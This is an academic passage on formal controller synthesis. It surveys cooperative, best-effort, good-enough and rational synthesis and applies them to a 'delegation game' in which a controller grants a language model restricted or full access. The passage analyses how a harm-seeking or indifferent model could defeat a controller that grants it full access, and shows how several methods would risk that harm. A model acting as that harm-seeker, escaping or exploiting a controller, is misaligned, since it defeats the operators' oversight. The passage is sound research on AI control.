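Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer (2015), in *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, rank controllers by how far they secure the assumptions and the guarantees. Their ranking uses the operator G⟨E⟩. A controller satisfies G⟨E⟩ψ if, from every history it allows, some continuation that it also allows satisfies ψ, where ψ applies to the whole play from its first step. (In this notation, a gracious strategy for an obliging game is one that satisfies S and G⟨E⟩W.)

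They build the levels from seven conditions. Three must hold on every play:

- A → Gua
- Gua
- A

The other four must always remain possible:

- G⟨E⟩(A and Gua)
- G⟨E⟩Gua
- G⟨E⟩A
- G⟨E⟩(A → Gua)

A level is any combination of these conditions, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Most are redundant. For example, Gua implies A → Gua, and A together with A → Gua implies Gua. Less obviously, A → Gua together with G⟨E⟩A implies G⟨E⟩(A and Gua). From every history, some continuation satisfies A, and since the implication holds on that play, Gua holds there too. After all such reductions, 15 combinations remain, including the empty one, which every controller satisfies.

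Six of the remaining levels guarantee A → Gua. Five of them appear in an example about an IT provider. The provider promises that whenever a customer's computer breaks, either the provider will eventually deliver a new one, or the computer will work again and free printing supplies will arrive. The assumptions are that the road to the customer is clear infinitely often, that the computer eventually works if a technician works on it while the road is clear, and that the road is not clear while the provider deliberately blocks it.

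| What the provider always does | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| blocks the road and does nothing else | A → Gua | The assumptions cannot hold, and once the computer breaks, nothing can fulfil the promise. |
| blocks the road but delivers supplies | (A → Gua) and G⟨E⟩Gua | The assumptions cannot hold, but the computer may start working again by itself. |
| sends a technician with supplies | (A → Gua) and G⟨E⟩A | The road can clear and the repair can succeed, which also fulfils the promise. |
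| delivers new computers but blocks the road | Gua | The promise holds regardless, but the assumptions cannot. |
| delivers new computers and leaves the road alone | Gua and G⟨E⟩A | The promise holds regardless, and the assumptions can hold too. |

The sixth and highest level, Gua and A, is out of reach because the provider cannot make other people clear the road. The third and fourth rows are incomparable because delivering new computers while blocking the road secures the guarantee but violates the assumptions, whereas sending a technician keeps the assumptions possible but relies on them to meet the guarantee. Majumdar and colleagues note that their non-conflicting controllers correspond to one level of this hierarchy, the third row.

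The other eight levels don't guarantee A → Gua. They apply when no controller can guarantee it, and they let the controller do better than behave arbitrarily, as the aim "never give up" requires.

### Synthesizing a level, and climbing during a run

To synthesize a controller for a given level, Bloem and colleagues represent each controller as an infinite tree. Every branch is a sequence of environment moves, and every node carries the controller's output after the moves that lead to it. A tree automaton is a finite machine that accepts or rejects such trees. The construction has four steps:

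1. Translate A, Gua, "A → Gua" and "A and Gua" into deterministic Rabin automata, which read single plays.
2. For a condition that must hold on every play, run its automaton down every branch of the tree.
3. For a condition G⟨E⟩ψ, also run the automaton for ψ down every branch, but add a flag. At each node, mark exactly one successor "true" and the others "false". A branch with infinitely many "false" flags passes automatically. A branch whose flags are all "true" from some point on must satisfy ψ.
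4. Combine the automata for all the conditions in the level, and test whether the result accepts any tree. An accepted tree is a controller at that level.

The flag works because each node has exactly one branch from it that carries "true" flags forever, and this branch is the continuation that G⟨E⟩ψ requires. The automaton for ψ starts at the root, so it checks the whole play, including the part before the node.

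Because of step 3, the automaton rejects any controller that allows a finite history from which ψ can no longer be satisfied, even if only a bad move by the environment leads to that history. A controller that satisfies G⟨E⟩ψ must therefore enforce the safety part of ψ against every environment.

Sometimes a controller cannot reach a level at the start but can reach it later. After every history, a *maximally cooperative* controller plays at a highest level that any controller could still reach from there.

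In a variant of the delegation game, for example, the designer needs only one full-access task, so Gua is "G not-b and F d2", and the designer assumes A′. The controller grants full access until the model completes a task, and only restricted access from then on. Before d2, it guarantees only A′ → Gua, because the model could still choose b. After d2, no move by the model can lead to b or undo the finished task, and the controller never visits m2 again. Both Gua and A′ then hold whatever the model does, so the controller has moved from the lowest of the six levels to the highest.

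To synthesize such controllers, Bloem and colleagues build one tree automaton for each of the 14 nontrivial levels and link them. Each automaton tracks the same information about A and Gua, so at any node the construction can redirect the run to the automaton for a higher level if that automaton still accepts some tree from there. The run only switches to higher levels, so it switches finitely often.

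The procedure takes doubly exponential time in the length of the LTL formulas, as ordinary LTL synthesis does. The translation in the first step can produce doubly exponentially many states and exponentially many acceptance conditions. The test in the last step takes time polynomial in the number of states and exponential in the number of conditions, so the total stays doubly exponential. Bloem and colleagues warn that in practice the automata, and possibly the controllers, are larger than in standard synthesis.

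### Who broke the assumption?

Adding G⟨E⟩A to the original specification of the delegation game, with A = GF d1 and Gua = φ, excludes the controller that always grants full access, because under that controller no continuation contains d1 from the first step. However, it also excludes every other controller.

To prove that no controller satisfies both A → φ and G⟨E⟩A, suppose that one does. If it ever grants full access, the model can move to b. No continuation from b contains d1, which contradicts G⟨E⟩A. So the controller must always grant restricted access. The model can then work at m1 forever, which makes A true. But d2 never occurs on that play, so φ is false, which contradicts A → φ.

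The first half of this argument also rules out G⟨E⟩φ, because φ is impossible after b and the controller can reach d2 only by granting full access. A → φ by itself is therefore the best available of the six levels that guarantee the implication.

The hierarchy's default advice is dangerous here. The controller that always grants restricted access does not guarantee A → φ. It does satisfy G⟨E⟩A, because from any point the model can work forever, and G⟨E⟩(A → φ), because from any point the model can idle forever, which makes A false. This level is incomparable with A → φ. In such cases, Bloem and colleagues suggest preferring the level that guarantees the implication "unless there are good reasons not to". A tool that followed this suggestion would reject the only controller that keeps the system safe and choose one that grants full access. The designer has a good reason not to follow it, but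 has to notice that reason and change the order of preference.

The level A → φ also includes controllers that behave quite differently. One starts with restricted access and switches between restricted and full access each time the model completes a task. If d1 recurs forever, then d2 does too and the play never reaches b, so this controller satisfies A → φ. The model can still make d1 recur as long as it has not moved to b. Yet this controller gets the same level as the one that makes d1 impossible from the start.

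Replacing GF d1 with A′ makes the problem clearer, because no controller can void A′. Always granting full access now satisfies A′ → φ legitimately. If the model does no harm, the play visits m2 infinitely often, so A′ requires d2 to occur infinitely often, and φ holds.

But the controller still fails G⟨E⟩A′, because the model may choose b, and after that no continuation satisfies "G not-b". The same history rules out G⟨E⟩φ. No other controller that guarantees A′ → φ does better, because satisfying G⟨E⟩A′ would require it to avoid m2 entirely, and then A′ would hold on every play while φ failed. So always granting full access again reaches only the level A → Gua, as it did when the controller voided GF d1 itself.

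We therefore can't tell from the level who voided the assumption. G⟨E⟩A fails if the controller takes away the environment's chance to fulfil A, or if the environment can irreversibly destroy that chance itself. Bloem and colleagues describe the second case, in which a controller may miss a level because it has to trigger a sequence of actions that the environment may get wrong. In their example, once the environment has succeeded, the controller can move up a level by never triggering the actions again. Under φ the controller can never move up this way, because every new full-access task requires another grant, which gives the model another chance to do harm.

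A reviewer can separate the two cases with Brenguier's condition for an assumption to restrict the controller. A controller is at fault if it allows some history after which A can still come true, but not in any continuation the controller allows. With A = GF d1, the controller that always grants full access is at fault from the first step, while the alternating controller never is. With A′, the full-access controller is never at fault, because once the play reaches b, A′ cannot come true under any controller.

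Majumdar and colleagues get a similar effect by requiring only that the environment's liveness assumptions remain possible. With their method, a designer can express the safety part of A′ by deleting the edge from m2 to b. The controller that always grants full access then leaves A′ possible after every remaining history. But deleting the edge changes only the graph, and a harm-seeker with real credentials can still take the action that the edge represented.

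## Strategies that do their best when none wins

φ is realizable under the assumption A′, but A′ includes almost everything a designer would want to establish about the model. A designer who won't assume that much can instead require less of the controller. When no controller wins, some still do better than others, and a synthesis tool can return one that no other controller improves on.

### Dominance and the value of a history

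For a given goal, one controller dominates another if it achieves the goal against every environment strategy that the other succeeds against. It strictly dominates the other if it also achieves the goal against some environment strategy that the other fails against. A controller is admissible, or *best-effort*, if no controller strictly dominates it. Requiring a controller to be admissible assumes nothing about the environment, so it is much weaker than assuming that the language model itself plays admissibly.

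Comparing controllers directly would mean comparing infinitely many strategies. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021), in *Best-Effort Synthesis*, instead use a test that looks at one history at a time. Each history has a value:

- 1 if the controller can enforce the goal from there;
- 0 if it cannot, but some continuation achieves the goal;
- −1 if no continuation achieves the goal.

Each controller also has a value at each history it allows. The value is 1 if the controller achieves the goal from there against every environment strategy, −1 if it does so against none, and 0 otherwise. A controller is admissible exactly when its own value equals the history's value at every history it allows. Such a controller never gives up a certain win or the last chance of success.

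A controller that fails to attain the value of some history h is strictly dominated by one that behaves the same way except after h, where it does attain that value. Plays that avoid h do not change. On plays through h, the new controller either always succeeds where the old one could fail, or sometimes succeeds where the old one never did.

Conversely, suppose a controller attains the value everywhere, and a rival succeeds against some environment strategy that defeats the first controller. The two must make different moves at some history h. The value of h cannot be 1, because the first controller would then have won, or −1, because the rival would then have lost, so it is 0. Since the moves differ, the environment can respond to them so that the first controller succeeds and the rival fails. The rival therefore does not dominate the first controller.

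An admissible controller always exists in these games. At histories of value 1 it follows a winning strategy. At histories of value 0 it follows a path that achieves the goal, and picks a new one whenever the environment leaves that path. At histories of value −1 it can do anything.

If the goal is winnable from the start, the admissible controllers are exactly the winning ones. Any controller that isn't winning fails against some environment strategy, so a winning controller strictly dominates it. Nothing can strictly dominate a controller that never fails. A designer therefore loses nothing by asking for a best-effort controller first, because it will be a winning controller whenever one exists.

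### What best effort costs

Without assumptions, the algorithm solves two games on the same graph. The first is the ordinary hostile game, which gives the winnable positions and a winning strategy for them. In the second, both players cooperate, so the algorithm only has to find paths that achieve the goal. The controller uses the first solution at winnable positions and the second elsewhere. *FONDANT* (2026) builds best-effort plans for uncertain domains in the same way.

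Given an assumption A, the algorithm also computes the positions from which the environment can still enforce A and restricts the cooperative search to them. The earlier upper bound was quadruply exponential, but the whole problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary synthesis. A tool that returns a best-effort controller therefore has the same worst-case complexity as one that stops at "unrealizable".

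In ordinary synthesis, a designer can replace an enforceable assumption A about the environment with the implication A → goal without changing whether a suitable controller exists. But a best-effort strategy for A → goal can be very different from a best-effort strategy for the goal against environments that enforce A. Aminof and colleagues illustrate this with the Star Wars droid C-3PO, whose captors make him load boxes onto a ship. They will dismantle him if he stops while boxes remain, or if any remain when the ship leaves. He wants to survive until his rescue, so against captors who follow these rules he should keep loading.

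If the rules are only the premise of an implication, refusing to load also counts as best effort. Some possible captors would spare him if he refused, but would send the ship off early and dismantle him if he loaded. Against them, refusing satisfies the implication because sparing him breaks the rules, while loading violates it because they follow the rules and he dies. No strategy that loads can therefore dominate one that refuses, although refusing is fatal against any captors who follow the rules.

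The same thing happens in the delegation game with the assumption GF m1 → GF d1. Always granting restricted access is a best-effort strategy for the goal "assumption → φ", because the model can make that implication true by idling forever and breaking the assumption. Against models that enforce the assumption, this strategy never achieves φ. A designer who wants a best-effort strategy should therefore use the assumption to restrict the environment's strategies and leave it out of the goal.

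### Succeeding wherever success is possible

*Good-Enough Synthesis* (Almagor and Kupferman, 2020) defines a stricter standard. An input sequence is hopeful if some output sequence, chosen with full knowledge of the inputs, would satisfy the specification. A good-enough controller must satisfy the specification on every hopeful input sequence and may behave arbitrarily on the rest.

For example, suppose a specification requires that a request and a grant occur together infinitely often, and that both are absent infinitely often. The environment can defeat every controller by never sending a request. But a controller that grants exactly when a request arrives succeeds on every hopeful sequence. Almagor and Kupferman reduce the problem to ordinary synthesis for the condition "if any outputs could satisfy the specification on these inputs, the actual outputs do", and show that the problem, like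 ordinary synthesis, is 2EXPTIME-complete. *Synthesizing Good-Enough Strategies for LTLf Specifications* (2021) proves that the reduction does not carry over to specifications about finite runs.

Unlike a best-effort controller, a good-enough controller does not always exist. For the unrealizable specification "the output is on exactly when the next input will be on", every input sequence is hopeful, because someone who knew the inputs in advance could choose the right outputs. A good-enough controller would therefore have to be a winning one, and an unrealizable specification has no winning controller.

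The delegation game has no good-enough controller for φ either. Suppose each round's input lists what the model would do under each level of access, and the controller sees it only after choosing. If the controller ever grants full access, it fails against a model that would do harm under full access in the first such round and work in all later ones. That input sequence is hopeful, because restricting access until after that round would have avoided the harm. If the controller never grants full access, it fails on the hopeful sequence in which the model always works.

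The answer changes if the model must commit first, for instance by submitting a program that the controller inspects before choosing which credentials to run it with. The controller can then grant full access exactly when the program is work. This strategy achieves φ on every hopeful sequence and prevents harm on all sequences. It relies on the filter classifying programs correctly and on the program doing only what the filter inspected.

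### Best effort in the delegation game

For φ, every history that has not reached b has value 0, because the model can still defeat any controller but can also cooperate by working whenever it gets full access. A history that has reached b has value −1.

Always granting full access is admissible. To prove this, suppose that a rival dominates this controller, and let h be a history at which the rival first grants restricted access. Consider a model that makes its moves in h, then always works if it gets full access at h and idles forever otherwise. The controller that always grants full access achieves φ against this model. The rival does not, because d2 never occurs again, so it does not dominate the controller.

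The controller that always grants restricted access is the only one that enforces G not-b, but it is not admissible. Under it d2 never occurs, so it never achieves φ, whatever the model does. The controller that always grants full access cannot do worse against any model, and it achieves φ against a model that always works, so it strictly dominates the restricted one.

This happens because φ is either true or false of a play. A play that ends in harm and a play in which the model safely completes a million restricted-access tasks both count as failures, so avoiding harm does not count in the controller's favor if φ fails anyway. A method that does its best on a joint goal can therefore risk violating the safety part for a chance of meeting the whole goal.

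Dominance is also little help in deciding how to extend trust. A controller that grants restricted access for a thousand rounds and full access after that is admissible too. Neither this controller nor one that grants full access immediately dominates the other, because one model might work only if trusted at once and another only after a trial period. Dominance does not depend on which of these models is more plausible. Aminof and colleagues point out that an assumption can settle such a comparison by excluding one of the two environments.

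However, dominance rules out a sensible precaution. Suppose a controller permanently withdraws full access after the model has idled a hundred times. φ is still possible at that point, but the withdrawal makes it impossible, so the controller is not admissible. An admissible controller can withdraw access temporarily, but it can do so permanently only after b, when it is too late.

De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024) use dominance to define blame in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*. Under their definition, an agent is inexcusably responsible for an outcome if another strategy would have prevented it and dominates the chosen strategy for the goal of avoiding that outcome. Which controller is blamed therefore depends on the goal the designer specifies. If the goal is φ and the model would always have worked, a controller that always grants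 restricted access is inexcusably responsible for the failure of φ. If the goal is only G not-b, a controller that grants full access is inexcusably responsible for any resulting harm.

### Over-optimistic robots

A similar problem arises in robotics. In *Beyond Winning Strategies*, Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian (2024) study games in which a robot must reach a goal at the lowest total cost while a human acts in the same space. In one small game, one strategy guarantees that the robot reaches the goal at a cost of at most 10. Another can reach it at a cost of 1 if the human helps, but might never reach it. Both are admissible because each does better against some human behaviour. When costs matter, an admissible strategy can therefore leave a position from which the robot could guarantee reaching the goal, in the hope of reaching it at a lower cost.

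They propose *admissible winning* strategies, which are admissible and also enforce the goal wherever it is enforceable. Such strategies always exist. In a grid world where the robot starts at a winnable position, an admissible strategy may send it west, where success depends on the other player, or north, where it can succeed whatever the other player does. An admissible winning strategy sends it north. Admissible winning strategies don't help with φ, because φ is not winnable from any position in the delegation game.

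*Admissibility Over Winning* (Muvvala and Lahijanian, 2024) also covers positions from which the robot has no winning strategy. The robot plays a winning strategy if it has one. Otherwise it looks for an admissible strategy that is safe, meaning that play never reaches a position where the task has become impossible. If there is none, it assumes that the human will avoid the moves that would make the task impossible.

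In Muvvala and Lahijanian's pick-and-place experiment, the human could move a block out of the robot's reach, so no safe admissible strategy existed at the start. The robot tried to grasp the block anyway, and once it succeeded, such a strategy existed. The game had 22,545 states, and reported synthesis times ranged from 0.29 to 24.48 seconds, depending on the kind of strategy. They warn that the robot may be overly optimistic when it must rely on the human's restraint.

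The delegation game shows how serious this can be. The method is for tasks that end, so suppose the goal is to complete one full-access task without harm. The only safe controller always grants restricted access. It can never reach the goal, so it is not admissible. The method then assumes that the model won't choose b, and returns a controller that grants full access at some point. It puts safety ahead of optimism only when staying safe leaves some chance of reaching the goal.

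### Enforcing safety before doing one's best

The remedy is to choose a best-effort controller only from those that enforce G not-b. The designer can compute one by solving the hostile game for G not-b and then running best-effort synthesis on the positions and moves that the solution allows. In the delegation game, the only controller left is the one that always grants restricted access. The designer has to accept that another controller strictly dominates it for φ, because every admissible controller for φ grants full access at some point and so risks harm.

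The second step needs a goal that safe controllers can still achieve. If the controller can also switch the model off for good, φ cannot be used to rank that choice against always granting restricted access, because neither can achieve φ. GF d1 can be used to rank them, as it could when it was the weak objective of an obliging game. With GF d2, the obliging game has no solution, but the two-step method still returns a safe controller, which may be the one that switches the model off.

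Other methods restrict the comparison in similar ways. Almagor and Kupferman let a designer split a specification into a part that must hold on all inputs and a part that must hold only on hopeful ones. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), which deals with uncertain probabilities, looks for best-effort policies only among policies that are optimal in the worst case. Krishna and colleagues test for dominance only among strategies they call graceful.

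A designer with more than two goals can rank them. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025) uses a list of increasingly demanding goals, in which achieving one goal also achieves those before it. After every history, the controller enforces the highest goal it can and acts so that the highest further goal compatible with this remains possible. If the environment cooperates in a way that makes a higher goal enforceable, the controller then enforces that goal.

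In their example, a robot must clean an office and should preferably also clean a laboratory behind gates that a building manager can close. A best-effort strategy for both rooms may visit the laboratory first, get locked in, and never clean the office. The ranked method cleans the office first and then the laboratory if the gates are still open. The number of games it solves is quadratic in the number of goals. For the delegation game, a suitable list would start with G not-b, then add GF d1, then GF d2. The same ordering principle selects the controller that always grants restricted access.

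*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each objective a weight. Its *max-guarantee* method commits in advance to the most valuable set of objectives that a single controller can enforce. *Max-observation* maximizes the total value achieved in the worst case, but lets different plays achieve different objectives. For example, suppose a robot must choose between a path on which it is guaranteed to reach one room and a path on which the environment decides which two of four other rooms it can visit. Max-guarantee chooses the first path and max-observation chooses the second. An incremental version also raises its target whenever the environment's moves allow it.

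They tested these methods on a laptop, using 1,145 unrealizable specifications with 2 to 50 objectives each and a limit of 300 seconds per specification. Max-guarantee solved 1,060, max-observation solved 1,005, and two algorithms for the incremental version solved 1,006 and 1,008. Max-observation secured a higher value than max-guarantee in only 16 cases, so committing in advance rarely lowered the secured value on these benchmarks.

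Weighting the objectives brings back a similar gamble for a controller that supervises a language model. A method that maximizes total weight will give up G not-b if doing so secures two other objectives, each with the same weight. Cao and colleagues also let the designer fix a set of objectives that the controller must guarantee before it maximizes the rest, and G not-b should be in that set.

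## Giving the model an objective: rational synthesis

A controller that puts G not-b first never grants full access, even to a worker, because its specification doesn't include the model's objective. In rational synthesis, the designer also writes an objective for the environment, and the controller only has to succeed against an environment that pursues that objective competently. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin (2024), in *As Soon as Possible but Rationally*, argue that goals are often easier to write down than behaviour, since a detailed model of a human or a sophisticated robot may be too complex to build even when its main goals are clear. With a language model, the difficulty is nearly the reverse, because the filter already reduces its behaviour to a handful of moves while its goals are in doubt.

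### One proposed equilibrium, or all of them

*Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009) introduced the problem with a file-sharing example. Two agents each want to download infinitely often, neither gains anything by uploading, and each can download only what the other uploads. The first agent cannot guarantee its downloads against a hostile partner. But suppose it announces that it will play tit for tat, uploading at the first step and then copying the other agent's previous action. The second agent now gets its downloads only if it also uploads infinitely often, so pursuing its own objective fulfils the first agent's.

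In general, the controller has an objective φ and the agents that make up the environment have objectives ψ1, …, ψn. Once the controller's strategy is fixed, the agents play a game among themselves, and their strategies are in Nash equilibrium if no agent gains by changing its own alone. The definition ignores the controller's incentives, because the controller is a program that will keep to its strategy anyway. The problem comes in two forms:

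- In the *cooperative* form, the designer looks for a controller and a strategy for each agent, such that the agents' strategies are in equilibrium and the resulting play satisfies φ. The designer proposes these strategies and supposes that the agents will keep to them.
- In the *non-cooperative* form, the designer looks for a controller such that every equilibrium among the agents produces a play that satisfies φ.

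In *Synthesis with rational environments*, Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi (2016) proposed the non-cooperative form because a rational agent has no reason to prefer the suggested strategy to another that serves it equally well. Sometimes the designer also has no way to communicate a suggestion. In their example, a system decides which of two agents may download, and it may let one download only if the other has just uploaded. The system needs both to upload infinitely often. The designer can propose tit for tat to both agents, and neither gains by abandoning it. But two agents that never upload are also in equilibrium, because an agent that starts uploading alone helps only the other. The example therefore has a solution in the cooperative form but not in the non-cooperative form.

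A system prompt that tells a language model how to behave is a proposal of this kind. The cooperative form assumes that the model will follow the prompt if deviating from it would not better achieve the model's objective.

To succeed in every equilibrium, a controller often has to give the agent an incentive. *The Complexity of Rational Synthesis* (Condurache, Filiot et al., 2016) illustrates this with three states. The agent starts in state 1, where it can stay or move to state 2. In state 2, the controller can stay or move to state 3. The controller succeeds if the play reaches state 2, and the agent succeeds if it reaches state 3. If the controller's strategy is to stay in state 2 forever, the agent gains nothing by leaving state 1 and may never do so. If the controller's strategy is to move eventually to state 3, every best response by the agent enters state 2, and both succeed.

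### What each equilibrium notion supposes

Fisman and colleagues define rational synthesis for three kinds of equilibrium, which differ in what the agents have to know about each other.

In a *dominant-strategy* equilibrium, each agent's strategy does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other agents do. An agent can choose such a strategy without knowing the others' plans, but in many games some agents have no dominant strategy.

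In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response only to the strategies the others actually use, so the agents must correctly predict what the others will do. Fisman and colleagues consider this reasonable for a published technical standard, since a programmer who implements one usually assumes that other programs follow it too. But if one agent departs from its strategy, the equilibrium no longer guarantees anything to the others.

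A Nash equilibrium can also depend on a threat that nobody would carry out. In the Ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. The first player demanding everything and the second rejecting every proposal is a Nash equilibrium, but if the first player offered the second a share, rejecting it would be irrational. A *subgame-perfect* equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring each agent's strategy to be a best response after every history, including histories that the equilibrium never produces. It therefore assumes that agents see earlier moves and expect each other to act rationally even after someone deviates.

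When a single language model is the whole environment, all three notions lead to the same plays. The model has no other agents to predict or threaten, so it chooses a best response to the controller. The best responses are exactly those that achieve its objective ψ, or all responses if none achieves it. Subgame perfection doesn't change the resulting play, because a response that will achieve ψ is still optimal at every later step, and an objective unachievable at the start stays unachievable.

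However, all three notions fix the controller's strategy first. In *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences*, Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2026) describe the controller as a leader that announces its strategy at the beginning and cannot change it in response to what the others do. Even a lone model must therefore know the controller's strategy and believe the controller will keep to it.

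### Finding a solution

For the cooperative form, an algorithm can choose the outcome first and then check that no losing agent had a reason to depart from it. Condurache and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. For each agent, compute the positions from which it could force its objective against all the other players together, including the controller. This means solving one hostile game per agent.
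2. Search for a play that satisfies φ and on which no losing agent ever visits one of its own positions from step 1.
3. Have every player follow this play. If an agent leaves it, the others join forces to make that agent fail.

If a losing agent passes through a position from which it could force its objective, it would gain by deviating there, so the play cannot be an equilibrium outcome. If it never passes through such a position, the others can defeat it after any deviation, because the game is determined. Agents whose objectives the play fulfils have nothing to gain by deviating. The method works as stated for reachability objectives such as F b and for objectives such as GF d2 that do not depend on any finite prefix of the play. For safety objectives, step 2 applies only until the agent's first violation.

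Whether a play is an equilibrium outcome depends on what the controller would have done on other plays. Solving the non-cooperative form as a hostile game, in which the controller must ensure "if this play passes the test in step 2, it satisfies φ", therefore fails. In the three-state example, the play that stays in state 1 forever passes the test, because the agent cannot force its way to state 3 if the controller stays in state 2. The controller cannot prevent this play, so it loses the hostile game. But a controller committed to moving on to state 3 solves the non-cooperative problem, because staying in state 1 is then not a best response for the agent.

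Condurache and colleagues therefore examine the controller's whole strategy. A controller is a solution exactly when every play it allows either satisfies φ or passes through a point from which some agent that loses on this play could have won against this controller, whatever the other agents did.

A tree automaton can check this condition. It reads the controller's strategy as an infinite tree, guesses where each agent misses a chance, and verifies that the agent had a winning strategy there. The automaton records each agent's missed chances permanently, so the recorded sets change only a limited number of times along any branch. This lets the algorithm run in polynomial memory for simple objectives.

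### The delegation game with three objectives

With a single model whose objective is ψ, the condition becomes simple. A controller solves the non-cooperative form if it meets one of two requirements:

- every play it allows satisfies ψ → φ, and at least one of them satisfies ψ;
- every play it allows satisfies φ.

The first is the usual implication, with the model's objective ψ as the assumption, plus a condition that stops the controller from satisfying the implication just by making ψ impossible. If ψ is impossible, every response by the model is a best response, so the controller has to meet the second requirement, which amounts to winning the hostile game.

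For the worker, ψ is GF d2, which is equivalent to φ on this graph, so the implication holds on every play. Always granting full access also keeps GF d2 possible, so this strategy solves both forms. In every best response, the worker completes full-access tasks infinitely often and never does harm.

This result depends on b being a dead end. If play could return from b to c, as it might if the damage were limited, a worker could occasionally do harm and still complete infinitely many tasks. Always granting full access would then no longer achieve φ in every best response. The controller could fix this by granting full access until the first harm and only restricted access afterwards. The worker's best responses would then avoid b, if the filter recognizes harm and the worker knows the rule.

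For the indifferent model, ψ is true on every play, so the non-cooperative form requires φ on every play. This is the hostile game again, which no controller wins. Condurache and colleagues use the same construction to show that hostile games are a special case of the non-cooperative form. The cooperative form does have a formal solution, in which the designer proposes that the model always work and the model has no incentive to deviate. But the model has no incentive to work either, so the solution depends entirely on its accepting the proposal.

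Both the cooperative and non-cooperative forms fail for the harm-seeker. Any play that satisfies φ visits m2 infinitely often, and the harm-seeker can force b from m2, so step 2 of the cooperative algorithm rejects every such play. In the non-cooperative form, harm becomes the best response if the controller grants full access even once, but the controller never gets d2 without granting it.

A model can also be useful without sharing the designer's goal. Suppose its objective is GF d1, perhaps because its training rewarded only sandboxed tasks. The controller that alternates between restricted and full access after each completed task then achieves φ in every best response, since the model must complete the full-access task to return to the sandboxed tasks its objective requires. A controller that always grants full access fails with the same model because it makes GF d1 impossible, so every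 response, including a harmful one, is a best response. The cooperation hierarchy put both controllers at the same level when GF d1 was the assumption, but the non-cooperative form accepts only the first.

### What the worker has to know

Suppose the controller grants full access but withdraws it permanently once the model has idled a hundred times. Dominance ruled out this precaution, but rational synthesis allows it. A worker that knows the rule never idles a hundred times, so φ holds in every best response. A worker with the same objective that does not know the rule may idle a hundred times and lose access permanently, since GF d2 is compatible with any finite amount of idling.

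A false belief can be worse than ignorance. Suppose the controller will always grant full access, but the worker wrongly believes that the current grant is the last. The worker then believes that GF d2 is already unreachable, so every move, including b, is a best response to the controller it believes it faces. A rational model with the designer's goal can therefore do permanent harm because it misjudged the controller.

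This happens because the worker's objective is all or nothing. Kupferman and colleagues point out that in the Boolean setting, agents that fail to meet their objectives have no incentive to follow any strategy. They also study objectives that assign a whole-number reward to each combination of satisfied formulas, and show that this does not make the problem harder. For example, a worker could get a reward of 2 for completing full-access tasks infinitely often, 1 for failing to do so but causing no harm, and 0 for causing harm. It would still avoid b when it thought its access was about to end. But the designer would have to know that the model values harmlessness separately from its work.

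A model that works at every grant achieves φ if the controller always grants full access, even if the model has no information or wrong information about the controller. However, the objective GF d2 does not imply this behavior. A designer who relies on it is again assuming A′, which states that the model never does harm and keeps completing full-access tasks if it keeps getting full access.

To derive good behaviour from the objective alone, the designer needs a model that can find out the controller's strategy, relies on it, and can work out a best response. The operators also have to keep to the announced strategy. If they can replace the controller at any time, the model has to predict what they will do, and the announcement may be of little use. Rational synthesis therefore needs an environment that tailors its behaviour to the controller. When Aminof and colleagues defined synthesis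 under assumptions, they thought it too pessimistic to guard against such an environment.

### One model with several goals

A language model may have several goals that conflict. We can represent each goal as a separate agent and look for Nash equilibria, but this excludes cooperation between the agents. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin also study a single environment that weighs its goals together and chooses a *Pareto-optimal* play. A play is Pareto-optimal if no other play the controller allows does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. In the non-cooperative form, the controller must achieve φ on every Pareto-optimal play.

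Suppose the model has two objectives, GF d2 and F b, that no play can achieve together. If the controller always grants full access, endless work and harm are both Pareto-optimal, because endless work achieves GF d2 and harm achieves F b. The controller therefore fails, since the definition doesn't rank either outcome above the other.

Adding more harmless goals doesn't help. If a controller allows some play that achieves a goal, it also allows a Pareto-optimal play that achieves it, because a Pareto improvement keeps every goal already met. A model with ninety-nine harmless goals and the goal F b therefore defeats every controller, just as a harm-seeker does. To get a better answer, the designer would have to know how the model trades off its goals.

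### What the two forms cost

For LTL objectives, both forms are 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as synthesis against a hostile environment. Fisman and colleagues derive the lower bound from an agent whose objective is "true". That argument works only for the non-cooperative form, because in the cooperative form the designer can propose that such an agent help. An agent with the objective "φ fails" gives the lower bound for both forms. If φ holds in an equilibrium with this agent, no response by the agent could have made φ fail, so the controller also wins against a hostile environment.

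The table gives bounds, mostly from Condurache and colleagues, for simpler objectives on an explicit game graph. Büchi objectives require the play to visit a given set of states infinitely often, and co-Büchi objectives require it to visit a given set only finitely often. P stands for polynomial time and PSPACE for polynomial memory.

| Objectives | Cooperative, any number of agents | Cooperative, fixed number | Non-cooperative, any number | Non-cooperative, fixed number |
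|---|---|---|---|---|
| safety or reachability | NP-complete | P | PSPACE-complete | P |
| Büchi | P | P | PSPACE-complete | P |
| co-Büchi | NP-complete | P | PSPACE-complete | P |
| parity | NP-complete | P | PSPACE-hard, in EXPTIME | NP-hard and coNP-hard, in PSPACE |
| LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

The known complexity bound for cooperative parity games with a fixed number of agents has improved since 2016. The only step without a known polynomial-time algorithm was solving a hostile parity game for each agent, and the algorithm of Lu and colleagues now solves that step in polynomial time. The non-cooperative form is NP-hard for parity objectives even with only two agents besides the controller, so it is harder than the hostile game unless P = NP.

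*The Complexity of LTL Rational Synthesis* (Kupferman and Shenwald, 2024) gives tight complexity bounds separately in terms of the size of the game graph, the controller's objectives and the agents' objectives. It also adds hostile players and combines the two forms. Separate bounds are useful to a designer because a large graph with short formulas is a very different problem from a small graph with long ones. For instance, the method of Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi runs in time polynomial in the size of the graph if the formulas are fixed.

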